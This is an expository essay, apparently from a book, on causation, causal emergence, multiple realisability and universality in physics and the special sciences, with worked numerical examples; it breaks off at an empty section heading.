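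James Woodward reaches a similar result from a theory of causation based on interventions. On this theory, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in a way that affects Y only through X, would change Y. Woodward argues that, by the second premise, the temperature can't change while the microstate stays the same. A defender of exclusion therefore can't show that temperature causes nothing by changing it with the microstate held fixed and observing no effect.

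One weakness of proportionality is that it depends on which alternatives one considers. Laura Franklin-Hall pointed out in 2016 that if the triangle could only have been scarlet or cyan, then scarlet is also proportional, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and wouldn't have pecked at cyan. Red is more proportional than scarlet only if the alternatives include other shades of red, and the theory needs a reason for including them. A forecaster often has one, since the pigeon will meet other shades.

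Kim could also reply that proportionality picks out the best explanation, while the microstate is still the cause. His argument remains largely convincing if causation is one state physically producing the next, but the exclusion premise has little support if causation is a matter of what would have happened had things been different. Whichever view of causation is right, agents who choose between actions need to know what would happen if they acted differently.

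### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 to settle the matter by measuring *effective information*, a quantity from earlier work by Tononi and Olaf Sporns. To calculate it, an investigator sets the system to each of its states with equal probability, lets it run for one step, and computes the mutual information between the initial state and the next one. If a coarse description of the system scores higher than the fine one, Hoel and his co-authors call this *causal emergence*.

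Their best-known kind of example has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to one of those seven at random, and state 8 always stays where it is. Setting each state with probability ⅛ makes all eight next states equally likely, so the next state has an entropy of 3 bits. Someone who knows that the system started in state 8 has no remaining uncertainty. Someone who knows that it started in any other state still has log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The average is ⅞ × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the effective information is

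3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

The coarse description groups states 1 to 7 into one class and leaves state 8 as the other. The investigator sets each class with probability ½, and each class always leads to itself, so the coarse description scores 1 bit. On this measure, it has almost twice as much causal information as the fine description.

The main objection is that the investigator has changed the weights on the states as well as the description. Setting each class with probability ½ gives state 8 half of the total weight, where before it had an eighth. If the fine description is given the same weights, ½ for state 8 and 1/14 for each of the others, the next state has an entropy of 2.40 bits. The average uncertainty that remains once the current state is known is ½ × 2.81 = 1.40 bits, so the fine description also scores 1 bit. If the coarse description's two classes instead have weights ⅞ and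 ⅛, which match equal weights on the eight states, it scores only 0.54 bits.

| Weights | Eight states | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| ⅛ on every state | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| ½ on state 8, the rest shared equally | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same value in each row, and the apparent gain comes from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right. In general, if the weights stay the same, merging states cannot increase the mutual information between the start and the next step, so a coarse description can at most match the fine one.

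In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Scott Aaronson, an early critic, read causal emergence as a claim that reductionism is false. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Hoel defends changing the weights on the grounds that investigators do this whenever they study something large. Nobody testing whether a switch controls a light bulb would weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each. That is a good reason to weight the switch's two positions equally, but it doesn't show that the switch has more causal power than its atoms, since someone who could set the atoms could also use those weights.

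Hoel (2016) compares coarse-graining with the codes engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. The comparison is apt, but it also shows what is wrong with the stronger claim. Suppose a telephone line carries eight words. The eighth always arrives correctly, but each of the other seven is equally likely to come out as any of those seven. A sender can treat the seven as one signal, using it half the time and the eighth word the other half. This transmits 1 bit per word, the most any code can achieve on this line. The code uses the line's full capacity but does not increase it.

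Equal weights also affect measures meant to avoid a forecaster's choices. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, measures how much an outcome narrows down what could have produced it. In the Game of Life, 140 of the 512 possible arrangements of a cell and its neighbours make the cell live at the next step, so finding it alive gives log₂(512/140) = 1.87 bits about the previous arrangement, while finding it dead gives only 0.46 bits. Balduzzi prefers this kind of measure to predictability because a forecaster has to decide what to predict. But treating all 512 arrangements as equally likely is also a decision, and some occur much more often than others in a running game.

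#### Merging states that behave differently

The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee found a different problem. Maximising effective information can merge states that have different effects, as in this chain:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fine description scores 0.73 bits. Merging A and B raises the score to 0.76, the highest available, so this chain counts as causally emergent. The merged description gives the probability of moving from {A,B} to C as 0.1, the average of the two rows. This is wrong for both states, because the probability of moving to C in one step is 0 from A and 0.2 from B. Eberhardt and Lee call setting such a class an ambiguous manipulation, because the result depends on which member the investigator sets.

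They also showed that the answer can depend on how often the investigator takes measurements. In one of their three-state systems, an investigator merges two of the states when studying single steps, but none when studying two steps at a time. It is hard to believe that the existence of a cause depends on how often someone measures the system.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) questions whether causal emergence concerns causal power. To put the eight-state system into the class {1,…,7}, an investigator must put it into one of those seven states. Every coarse intervention is therefore also a fine one, and it is unclear what extra causation the coarse description could capture. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is *epistemic*, meaning that the coarse description is better for explaining and predicting the system, given what people can know and do. He considers this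 a worthwhile result, though it does not show that minds have powers their neurons lack.

#### The revised theory

Hoel acknowledges in *Now published* that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws". The 2025 theory starts from two simpler quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), and its *necessity* is 1 − P(e | not c). Hoel also uses versions of them based on entropy, which combine into a single score. For a description with n states, this score is

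mutual information between cause and effect ÷ log₂ n.

With equal weights, the eight-state description scores 0.54/3 = 0.18, the figure Dewhurst had already published, and the two-class description scores 1. Hoel correctly says that the revised theory no longer needs different weights at different scales to find causal emergence. With half the weight on state 8, the eight-state description scores ⅓ and the two-class description still scores 1.

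But the coarse description's gain now comes from dividing by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Both descriptions carry 1 bit about the next step, and the fine one scores lower because its eight states could have carried 3 bits. The score measures how reliably a description uses its states. If every state always leads back to itself, a description scores 1 whether it has eight states or two, although knowing the present state gives 3 bits about the next one with eight states and 1 bit with two. A forecaster would want to know both the reliability and the number of bits.

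The version with sufficiency and necessity is more illuminating. Suppose the effect is that the system will be somewhere in states 1 to 7 at the next step. State 3 is sufficient for this, and so is the class {1,…,7}. Six of the other seven states would also have led there, so with equal weights the necessity of state 3 is 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, while the necessity of the class is 1. The class has higher necessity because it leaves out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. This calculation quantifies Yablo's point about the pigeon and, like his argument, requires a specified range of alternatives.

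In the revision, Hoel deals with ambiguous manipulations by starting the fine and coarse descriptions from every possible state, comparing their predictions for the next five steps, and discarding any coarse-graining that disagrees with the fine description. Merging A and B would fail at the first step. A coarse-graining that passes gives the same forecasts whether the investigator merges states before or after combining time steps. However, Hoel doesn't show that the same scale would score highest at every rate of measurement.

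Eberhardt and Lee had also objected that the original theory picked out one scale, whereas scientists find causes at many. Hoel now adds up the gains along a path of successively coarser descriptions and measures how widely they are spread by their entropy. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one with more structure at intermediate scales has a spread of 2.07 bits and the other 1.67. These numbers depend on the path chosen, and Hoel leaves combining different paths for later work.

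Dewhurst's criticism still holds. Hoel accepts that the coarse descriptions are fully reducible, but says that the gains in sufficiency and necessity are irreducible "by definition". A definition can't show that a coarse intervention has any effect beyond that of the corresponding fine intervention.

Strangely, the theory also implies that no coarse variable can improve on the fine description of the flask if the gas is isolated and obeys Newton's laws. Each microstate then has one successor, and no two microstates have the same successor. This is the tightest possible connection between cause and effect, so the fine description already has the maximum score. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes under these conditions and replies that most scientific models include noise or outside influences. That may be so, but an agent with a thermometer needs temperature just as much in the Newtonian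 flask, because it can't measure the microstate.

### What a forecaster needs

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth don't score causal power in *Dynamical independence* (2021). They call a coarse variable *dynamically independent* if the microstate's past adds nothing to a forecast based on the variable's own past, a condition Rosas and colleagues call informational closure. They intend this to capture a coarse process with its own dynamical laws, distinct from the microscopic ones. Unlike Bedau's weak emergence, dynamical independence doesn't rule out a shortcut to the outcome. They also measure how far a variable falls short of independence. In the chain above, when an observer knows only that the system is in {A,B}, learning which state it is in gives another 0.11 bits about whether it will move to C at the next step. Merging A and B, which raises effective information, therefore makes the variable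 less independent.

Dynamical independence doesn't establish that a variable is a cause, or even that it is interesting. Rosas and colleagues note that a pure noise process can satisfy it without any underlying causal structure. Seth himself told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse description isn't enough for emergence, and that one must also say something about how the levels are related.

To forecast while ignoring the microstate altogether, though, an agent needs a variable with something close to dynamical independence, and an approximate version will usually do. The variable must also carry information about something the agent cares about, and its own rule must be simple enough to run in time. None of this requires strong emergence or novelty, although novelty is common in useful coarse variables. The centre of mass of a cloud of drifting dust, for instance, is easy to predict but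 not novel, since it moves in a straight line at constant speed, just as a single free particle would. Weak emergence in Bedau's sense is an obstacle, because the agent would have to simulate the system to learn the outcome.

A coarse variable can be useful for forecasting an outcome without being useful for changing it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring one on. To change the outcome, an agent needs a coarse variable that is a cause in Woodward's sense, and the effect must be much the same however the agent changes that variable. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated the second requirement with total cholesterol, which is the sum of several kinds that can have different effects on the heart. A doctor might use the total to estimate a patient's risk, but before prescribing a drug to lower it, the doctor has to know which kind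 the drug will lower.

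## Multiple realisability and why different details give the same behaviour

Two patients can have the same total cholesterol but different proportions of each type. This is an example of *multiple realisability*, in which many different microscopic arrangements, called *realisers*, can make up one coarse state or kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might consist of brain states in mammals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials. A forecaster can rely on such a kind only if its realisers behave alike in the ways that matter to the forecast. Philosophers first studied multiple realisability to find out whether physics could replace the other sciences, and that debate led them to ask why different realisers ever behave alike.

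### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam's example from the 1970s is a board with two holes, one round and 1 inch across, the other square and 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches. This explanation uses only geometry and the rigidity of the materials. One could in principle deduce the same result from the positions of all the atoms, but Putnam thought the deduction would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because it would bury the relevant facts under irrelevant ones. He concluded that physics can't explain everything the higher-level sciences explain.

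In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replies that a reduction only has to derive the higher-level law, whether or not the derivation is illuminating. Putnam also argued that physics alone can't yield the laws of economics, because they depend on circumstances that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg points out that some reductions within physics depend on such circumstances too. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's laws only if the Sun is much heavier than the planets, and the pressure of a gas depends on its container, yet most people accept both reductions as successful.

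Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, argues that the peg's atoms, unlike its colour, causally influence which hole it fits. Citing the colour therefore explains nothing, while citing the atoms explains more than most people want to know. Sober thinks that explanations can be broad or deep, and that choosing between these virtues is a matter of taste. A forecaster has a practical reason to prefer the broad explanation here, because it requires only a few measurements and works for any rigid peg. But a carpenter whose peg had started to swell in damp air would need to know what it was made of.

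### Fodor's argument against reduction

Some reductions are simple. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of a cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The rule then follows from how these substances react.

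Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that most sciences can't be reduced to physics like this. His example was Gresham's law. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more as a material, people hoard the more valuable kind and spend the other. Fodor's argument has four premises:

1. *Laws.* Economics and other "special" sciences (those other than basic physics) have laws about their own kinds, such as money.
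2. *Variety.* The physical realisers of these kinds have little in common. Some payments involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque.
3. *Bridges.* A special science reduces to physics only if a law links each of its kinds to a physical kind.
4. *No wild disjunctions.* "Wampum or dollar bills or signed cheques or…" is not a physical kind.

So economics doesn't reduce to physics. Fodor still held that every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, a view he called *token physicalism*.

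Fodor used "kind" to mean, roughly, a category that appears in a science's laws. Many accurate descriptions don't pick out a kind in this sense. For example, many objects have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but he knew of no science with a law about such objects.

Fodor also used the argument to explain why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. Suppose most realisers of a psychological state lead to a certain action, but one rare realiser leads to a seizure. The psychological law then has an exception, although the underlying physical laws have none. A psychologist could remove the exception by treating each realiser as a separate kind, but would then have no general law left.

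Fodor argued that if quite different neural structures can do the same psychological job, even someone who could see every neuron would need psychological categories to describe what those structures have in common. Reductionists, by contrast, might say that psychology exists only because neurons are too small and well hidden to observe easily.

### Objections to the argument

#### Are the realisers really different?

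In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro challenged the premise that the same kind of thing can be realised in many different ways. He didn't count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design as different realisations, because both remove corks in the same way. A corkscrew with two hinged arms and a waiter's folding corkscrew do work differently, but they may share few laws beyond the fact that both remove corks. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* describes Shapiro as denying that multiple realisation is widespread in nature while trying to protect the special sciences from the consequences.

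In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro examined supposed cases of multiple realisation in brains. In one, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could respond to light using this tissue, but it had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as the normal visual cortex does. Because the structure changed along with the function, the experiment is weaker evidence that very different structures can support vision than it first appears.

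In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that philosophers often describe psychological states broadly, so that a person and an octopus can both count as hungry, but describe brain states so narrowly that no two people ever share one. This mismatch makes multiple realisation look common.

These objections weaken the case for multiple realisation in psychology, but they don't affect Fodor's example, since shells and signatures differ on any reasonable description. The answer for psychology also doesn't settle the matter for every science. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* points out that even if mental processes were computations that could run on almost anything, this wouldn't explain why meteorology and geology exist as separate sciences.

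#### Reducing one structure at a time

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) questions whether reduction needs a single physical kind and suggests that laws link mental states to physical states within each type of structure. Pain might correspond to one kind of neural state in humans and another in reptiles. Kim argues that an engineer building a machine with mental states would need such laws, because controlling when a state does and doesn't occur requires knowing which physical condition is necessary and sufficient for it in that machine.

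This would reduce human pain and reptile pain separately. Sober accepts that such reductions may be possible but says they don't reduce pain in general. If psychologists have a law that covers both humans and reptiles, whether that law can be reduced is a further question.

#### Can a law contain "or"?

Fodor supported the ban on wild disjunctions with two laws: sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, and friction causes heat. It follows that "sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate production or heat", but Fodor doubted that anyone would call this a law.

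Sober replies that some laws already contain a hidden "or". At normal pressure, water boils if its surroundings are at 101 °C, or 102 °C, or any other temperature above 100 °C. The physical process is the same at each of these temperatures, whereas different realisers of money work in different ways, but Sober doesn't see why that difference should prevent a disjunction from appearing in a law. He sets out the general derivation as follows, where P and Q are higher-level properties, the As are the realisers of P and the Bs are the realisers of Q:

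- A₁ leads to B₁, A₂ leads to B₂, and so on for every realiser.
- Something has P exactly when it has one of the As.
- Something has Q exactly when it has one of the Bs.
- Therefore, P leads to Q.

Sober finds it hard to believe that the derivation leaves the higher-level law unexplained merely because it contains "or". He is right that it shows why the law holds in each case. But it assumes that every A leads to some B, which looks like a remarkable coincidence when the As have nothing in common.

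#### The jade dilemma

Kim used the same coincidence to argue against the premise that special sciences have their own laws. His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a jeweller measures the density of fifty pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, and gets about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre each time. These measurements are poor evidence about jade in general, because the next piece could be nephrite, which has a density of about 3.0.

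The same could be true of pain. If its realisers are as different as the two minerals, studies of human pain provide little evidence about pain in other creatures. For such studies to provide good evidence, the realisers must have something in common, which physics or biology might be able to identify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* says that Kim reversed the argument against reduction by using multiple realisability to cast doubt on the higher-level kinds themselves. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion that multiply realised psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

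A probability formula that Sober uses for a different purpose shows how much the dilemma matters to a forecaster. If P has two realisers, A₁ and A₂, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P).

Suppose every cigarette contains one of two harmful ingredients. Lifelong smokers have a 20% chance of lung cancer with the first and 10% with the second. If equal numbers of people smoke each type, the risk for smokers as a whole is 15%. If manufacturers switch so that 90% of smokers inhale the first ingredient, the risk rises to 19%, although each ingredient is as dangerous as before. A forecaster who knows only that someone smokes would still predict 15%.

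The risk stays the same for any mixture only if both ingredients are equally dangerous. This is the condition for lumping states of a Markov chain, applied to realisers. Multiple realisability doesn't ensure that the condition holds, because any coarse-graining that puts two microstates in one class creates a multiply realised variable, even if that variable predicts badly.

### Why is there anything except physics?

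Fodor (1997), in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, replied that pain needn't be like jade, which is either jadeite or nephrite and has no laws beyond those about the two minerals. Whether any laws cover pain in all its realisers is an empirical question, so the example of jade can't rule them out. This answers the objection that multiply realised kinds can't have laws, but it doesn't explain why any of them do.

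According to *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009), Fodor was struck that "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings" of particles should produce stable large-scale properties, and he admitted that he could not explain it. He said he expected to learn why there is anything except physics the day before he learned why there is anything at all.

Loewer distinguishes two ways in which special sciences might be independent of physics. On a modest view, they have their own concepts and evidence, but their laws hold because of the laws and facts of physics. For example, biologists could establish Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how atoms made them true. On a stronger view, which Loewer attributes to Fodor, physics does not fix all the facts about the kinds and laws of special sciences. Loewer finds this immensely implausible. If physical laws determine how every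 particle in an economy moves, they also determine whether people hoard gold, so an additional economic law would make no difference to what happens.

The modest view still has to explain why so many different arrangements of particles satisfy the same higher-level law. In *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000), the philosopher Robert Batterman proposed an answer based on the physics of phase transitions. Systems show *universality* when they differ microscopically but behave the same way at large scales. Batterman argued that their microscopic differences are irrelevant to the behaviour they share, and that physicists can derive this from the microscopic theory.

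### The central limit theorem

Statistics provides the simplest example of such a derivation. A Geiger counter near a weak radioactive source clicks once a minute on average. The waits between clicks follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and very long ones rare. Its *skewness* (lopsidedness) is 2, and its *excess kurtosis* (heaviness of the tails) is 6. Both are zero for the normal distribution, or bell curve.

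Adding the waits in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 keeps the standard deviation the same and changes each of the other features by a fixed factor. The procedure can be repeated on the results any number of times, with the same effect each round. The last column of the table gives the values for a sum of 100 waits divided by √100.

| Feature | Change per round | One wait | 100 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
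| Mean | multiplied by √2 | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | none | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | divided by √2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Excess kurtosis | divided by 2 | 6 | 0.06 |

The skewness and excess kurtosis of the average wait are also 0.2 and 0.06, since dividing by a different number doesn't affect either measure. By the *central limit theorem*, the rescaled sum of independent waits approaches a normal distribution around its mean, whatever distribution the individual waits have, as long as their standard deviation is finite. The normal distribution with mean zero is a *fixed point* of the procedure, because adding two independent variables with that distribution and dividing by √2 gives the same distribution.

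A forecaster who wants to know how long 100 clicks will take therefore needs only the mean and standard deviation of one wait. The total will average 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The normal distribution gives a 68% chance that the total is between 90 and 110 minutes, and the exact answer is also 68%. A single wait has an 86% chance of being within one standard deviation of its mean. The distribution of single waits still slightly affects the tails of the total, which exceeds 120 minutes 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution.

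The original distribution can still matter if the theorem's conditions fail. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has such heavy tails that its standard deviation is infinite, and the average of 100 values drawn from it is as widely scattered as a single value. Strong dependence between the values can also prevent their sum from approaching a normal distribution.

### The renormalisation group

The atoms in a magnet depend strongly on one another near its *critical temperature*, above which it loses its magnetism. Distant atoms are almost independent well away from that temperature, but close to it, patches of aligned atoms grow very large and the central limit theorem no longer describes the total magnetisation. Leo Kadanoff suggested in 1966 that physicists could study such a magnet in larger and larger blocks, and Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general method, the *renormalisation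 group*, in the early 1970s.

Picture the atoms as arrows on a grid, each pointing up or down and tending to match its neighbours. One version of the method has four steps:

1. Divide the grid into cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 arrows.
2. Replace each cube with one arrow that points the way most of its arrows do.
3. Shrink the new grid to a third of its size, so that the arrows are as close together as before.
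4. Calculate the interactions between arrows that would produce the new grid's statistics.

The physicist then repeats these steps on the new grid. Each round turns one list of interaction strengths into another and divides the *correlation length*, the distance over which arrows tend to agree, by three. Above the critical temperature, the arrows in successive grids look more and more independent, while below it they increasingly point the same way. At the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite when divided by three, so the interaction strengths can settle at a fixed point between order and disorder.

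Close to this fixed point, most differences between interaction strengths shrink with each round, as skewness did for the waiting times. The arrangement of atoms in the crystal and the exact reach of their short-range forces therefore stop mattering. The distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field grow instead. Physicists call features that grow "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant". Israeli and Goldenfeld, who coarse-grained cellular automata, judged a detail's relevance by whether it affected the microscopic future.

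The growth rate determines how the magnet behaves near the critical temperature. Let t be the fractional distance from that temperature, and suppose each round multiplies it by 3ʸ. After n rounds it is t × 3ⁿʸ. The grid stops looking critical once this is about 1, which happens when

3ⁿ ≈ t^(−1/y).

By then each arrow stands for a cube 3ⁿ atoms wide, and the arrows are correlated over only a few cubes. The original correlation length is therefore proportional to t^(−1/y). For this type of magnet in three dimensions, 1/y is about 0.63, so moving ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the correlation length about 4.3 times longer. Materials with different starting interactions share this exponent if they approach the same fixed point.

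Physicists can rarely carry out the fourth step exactly, because the new grid has many more kinds of interaction than the old one. So they usually keep only the most important interactions or use other approximations. The results agree with computer simulations and experiments.

#### Fluids and magnets

As a liquid and its vapour heat up in a sealed container, their densities converge, becoming equal at the fluid's critical temperature, T_c. Just below T_c, the difference in density is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where T is the temperature and β is a *critical exponent*. The magnetisation of a magnet falls to zero according to the same formula.

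In 1977, Ley-Koo and Green obtained a β of 0.327 ± 0.006 for the fluid sulphur hexafluoride. Wertheim and Buchanan reported 0.325 ± 0.005 for crystals of iron fluoride in 1967. (Neighbouring iron atoms in iron fluoride point in opposite directions, so the magnetisation is that of every second atom.) Calculations for the grid of arrows give 0.326. Bringing either material ten times closer to its critical temperature reduces the density difference or magnetisation by a factor of about 2.1.

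Density can behave like magnetisation because a small region of a fluid can be mostly full or mostly empty, much as an arrow in a magnet can point up or down. Both materials are also three-dimensional and have short-range forces. If the magnetisation can point in any direction, the exponent β is about 0.37 instead, and in a flat grid of up-or-down arrows it is exactly 1/8.

A forecaster can use the exponent without knowing what the material is made of, but can't predict the critical temperature without that knowledge. The critical temperature is about 46 °C for sulphur hexafluoride and about −195 °C for iron fluoride, because it depends on microscopic details that don't affect the exponent.

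### Parameters that stop mattering

Benjamin Machta, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna showed in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) how this loss of detail appears to someone fitting a model to data. They asked how precisely observations determine each parameter, or combination of parameters, and how this precision changes as the observations become coarser.

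Machta and colleagues modelled particles that hop along a line, with seven parameters for the rates of hopping up to three places left or right. An observer who sees the particles after a single hop can estimate all seven. After many hops, the observer can mostly tell only whether the number of particles is changing, how fast they drift and how fast they spread out, because other combinations of the rates have little effect. They found a similar pattern in a model of a magnet as a grid of arrows. Near the critical temperature, an observer who sees the grid only coarsely can still estimate the temperature and the external magnetic field, but can learn little about other combinations of interaction strengths.

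Two hopping rules illustrate the result:

| Chance of | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| staying put | 1/2 | 11/16 |
| moving one place left | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| moving one place right | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| moving two places left | 0 | 1/32 |
| moving two places right | 0 | 1/32 |

Neither rule causes any drift, and both have a variance of ½ per hop. After one hop, a particle is at its starting point with probability 50% under rule A and 69% under rule B. After a hundred hops, the probabilities are 5.63% and 5.66%. An observer who sees only the later positions would need a very large number of them to tell the rules apart.

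Drift becomes easier to detect as the number of hops grows. If a rule moves particles to the right by an average of 0.01 places per hop, the shift after 100 hops is one place, compared with a typical spread of seven. After 10,000 hops, the shift is 100 places and the spread is 71.

An agent can make good large-scale predictions with a wrong microscopic model because fitting the model to coarse data gets the important parameter combinations roughly right, and errors in the others hardly affect the forecast. The agent may still be badly wrong about small-scale events, such as a single hop.

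### Does the derivation reduce the coarse law?

Batterman's answer supports part of each side's case in the older debate. Fluids and magnets are different enough to count as multiple realisers, and their shared exponent supports induction from one to the other. But physicists also know that all the realisers approach the same fixed point. This common feature weakens the premise that their disjunction ("sulphur hexafluoride or iron fluoride or…") is wild, meaning an arbitrary list.

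In a 2014 paper, Batterman and Collin Rice argued that explaining universality requires showing that the systems' other features don't matter, as well as listing the features they share. The renormalisation group shows this using physics, so it reduces the coarse law in the sense that the law follows from a microscopic theory with suitable approximations.

Franklin (2022) argues in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences* that explaining autonomy in this way doesn't eliminate it. Franklin's main example is the nerve signal, which is autonomous from the movements of individual ions across a nerve cell's membrane. Once the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a pulse of nearly standard size, whichever ions pass through. Biologists can explain why the individual ions don't matter and still ignore them when predicting the pulse. This seems the right way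 to resolve the dispute, because the coarse law depends on physics for its truth, but a forecaster can use it without the microscopic details.

### Beyond physics

The mathematics of universality doesn't carry over automatically to biology or psychology. The grid of arrows has many similar parts with short-range interactions, and the same procedure can be repeated to describe it at larger and larger scales. A cell has thousands of different kinds of molecule, and nobody has a comparable procedure for getting from a description of cells to a description of economies.

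Models in biology often have parameter combinations that hardly affect their behaviour. In 2007, Ryan Gutenkunst, Sethna and colleagues examined 17 models of processes in cells and found that every model was far more sensitive to some combinations than to others. But this finding is about particular models, and it doesn't show that their insensitivity has the same source as a magnet's.

Natural selection can provide a different explanation for many biological kinds. It favours structures that have useful effects, however they produce them. David Papineau argued in *Can Any Sciences Be Special?* (2010) that selection can therefore explain why different realisers share an effect. Selection for one effect gives no reason, though, to expect the realisers to be alike in other ways. Birds and insects both use wings to fly, but a biologist can infer very little about a torn insect wing from how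 a bird's broken wing heals.

Engineers produce the same kind of uniformity on purpose. In an example from Rosas and colleagues, when a computer runs the instruction "c = a + b", the result depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. Digital circuits restore each signal to a standard high or low voltage, so small physical differences do not accumulate.

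Biological systems that differ in detail can also behave alike. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of nerve cells produces a regular rhythm that moves muscles in the stomach. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit in 2004, varying the properties of the cells and the strength of their connections. Hundreds of thousands of versions with widely different parameters produced realistic rhythms. A biologist can therefore predict the normal rhythm without measuring every connection. However, Lamont Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that real circuits from different crabs kept similar rhythms over a range of temperatures but behaved differently from one another once they became too warm. This is the kind of exception Fodor described, in which differences between realisers explain why a higher-level regularity fails.

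Shells, coins and bank transfers all work as money because people expect others to accept them, so the material is irrelevant to many predictions. Gresham's law is a partial exception, since it applies only when one kind of money is worth more than another as a material. An economist who knew the face value of every coin but not its metal couldn't predict which coins people would hoard. Adding one more coarse variable, the price of the metal, is usually enough to predict this without a description of the atoms.

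## Real patterns, natural kinds and the surplus of possible concepts

A shopkeeper sorts coins by face value, while an economist who wants to predict hoarding may sort the same coins by metal. Both groupings support good forecasts, so the success of one doesn't make the other a mistake. A system usually has many closed or nearly closed variables, and an agent needs more than closure to decide which of them to turn into concepts.

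Even a system of two faulty lamps has several closed variables. Suppose each lamp independently has a 10% chance per minute of switching on or off. Whether the left lamp is on is closed, as is whether the right lamp is on. Whether the two lamps match is also closed, because this changes only when exactly one lamp switches, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 from every state. In the long run, knowing one of these three variables gives no information about either of the others. There are 15 ways to group the pair's four states, and seven are closed, including the complete description and the trivial variable that never changes.

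Causal states don't remove this surplus, because they are unique only for a given choice of what to observe. Shalizi and Moore note that different choices can give finer, coarser or incomparable partitions.

### Patterns in noisy bar codes

One way to narrow the choice of concepts is to keep only the patterns that are really there. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real, as part of asking whether beliefs exist. He introduced the test with six images. A program printed each image as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It then reversed some of the dots at random, from 1% in the clearest image to 50% in the least clear.

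Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the reversed dots. If p is the share of dots that are reversed, the most efficient list takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Dots reversed | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
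| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. The bars are therefore real if using them to describe an image takes fewer bits than the number in the last column. In the noisiest image, using the bars saves no bits, so the data contain no such pattern, even though the same program made all six images.

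A pattern can pass the test without anyone noticing it. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, a reader would probably not see the bars, but the short description would still exist. An image also doesn't pass just because someone names it "F" and transmits that one letter, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot image would need names up to 900 bits long.

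Dennett's other example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. An observer can predict, without updating any cells, that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further along if nothing gets in its way. The cells themselves don't move. Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that a glider soon has no cells in common with its earlier self, so it persists only as a structure.

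Ladyman also thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science, because one can identify a glider only by looking at the grid. Scientists usually want several independent ways to identify the same object. Some physicists refused to accept that atoms exist until very different methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. Such agreement is better evidence that an object is real than the compression of a single dataset.

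### Two observers of the same data

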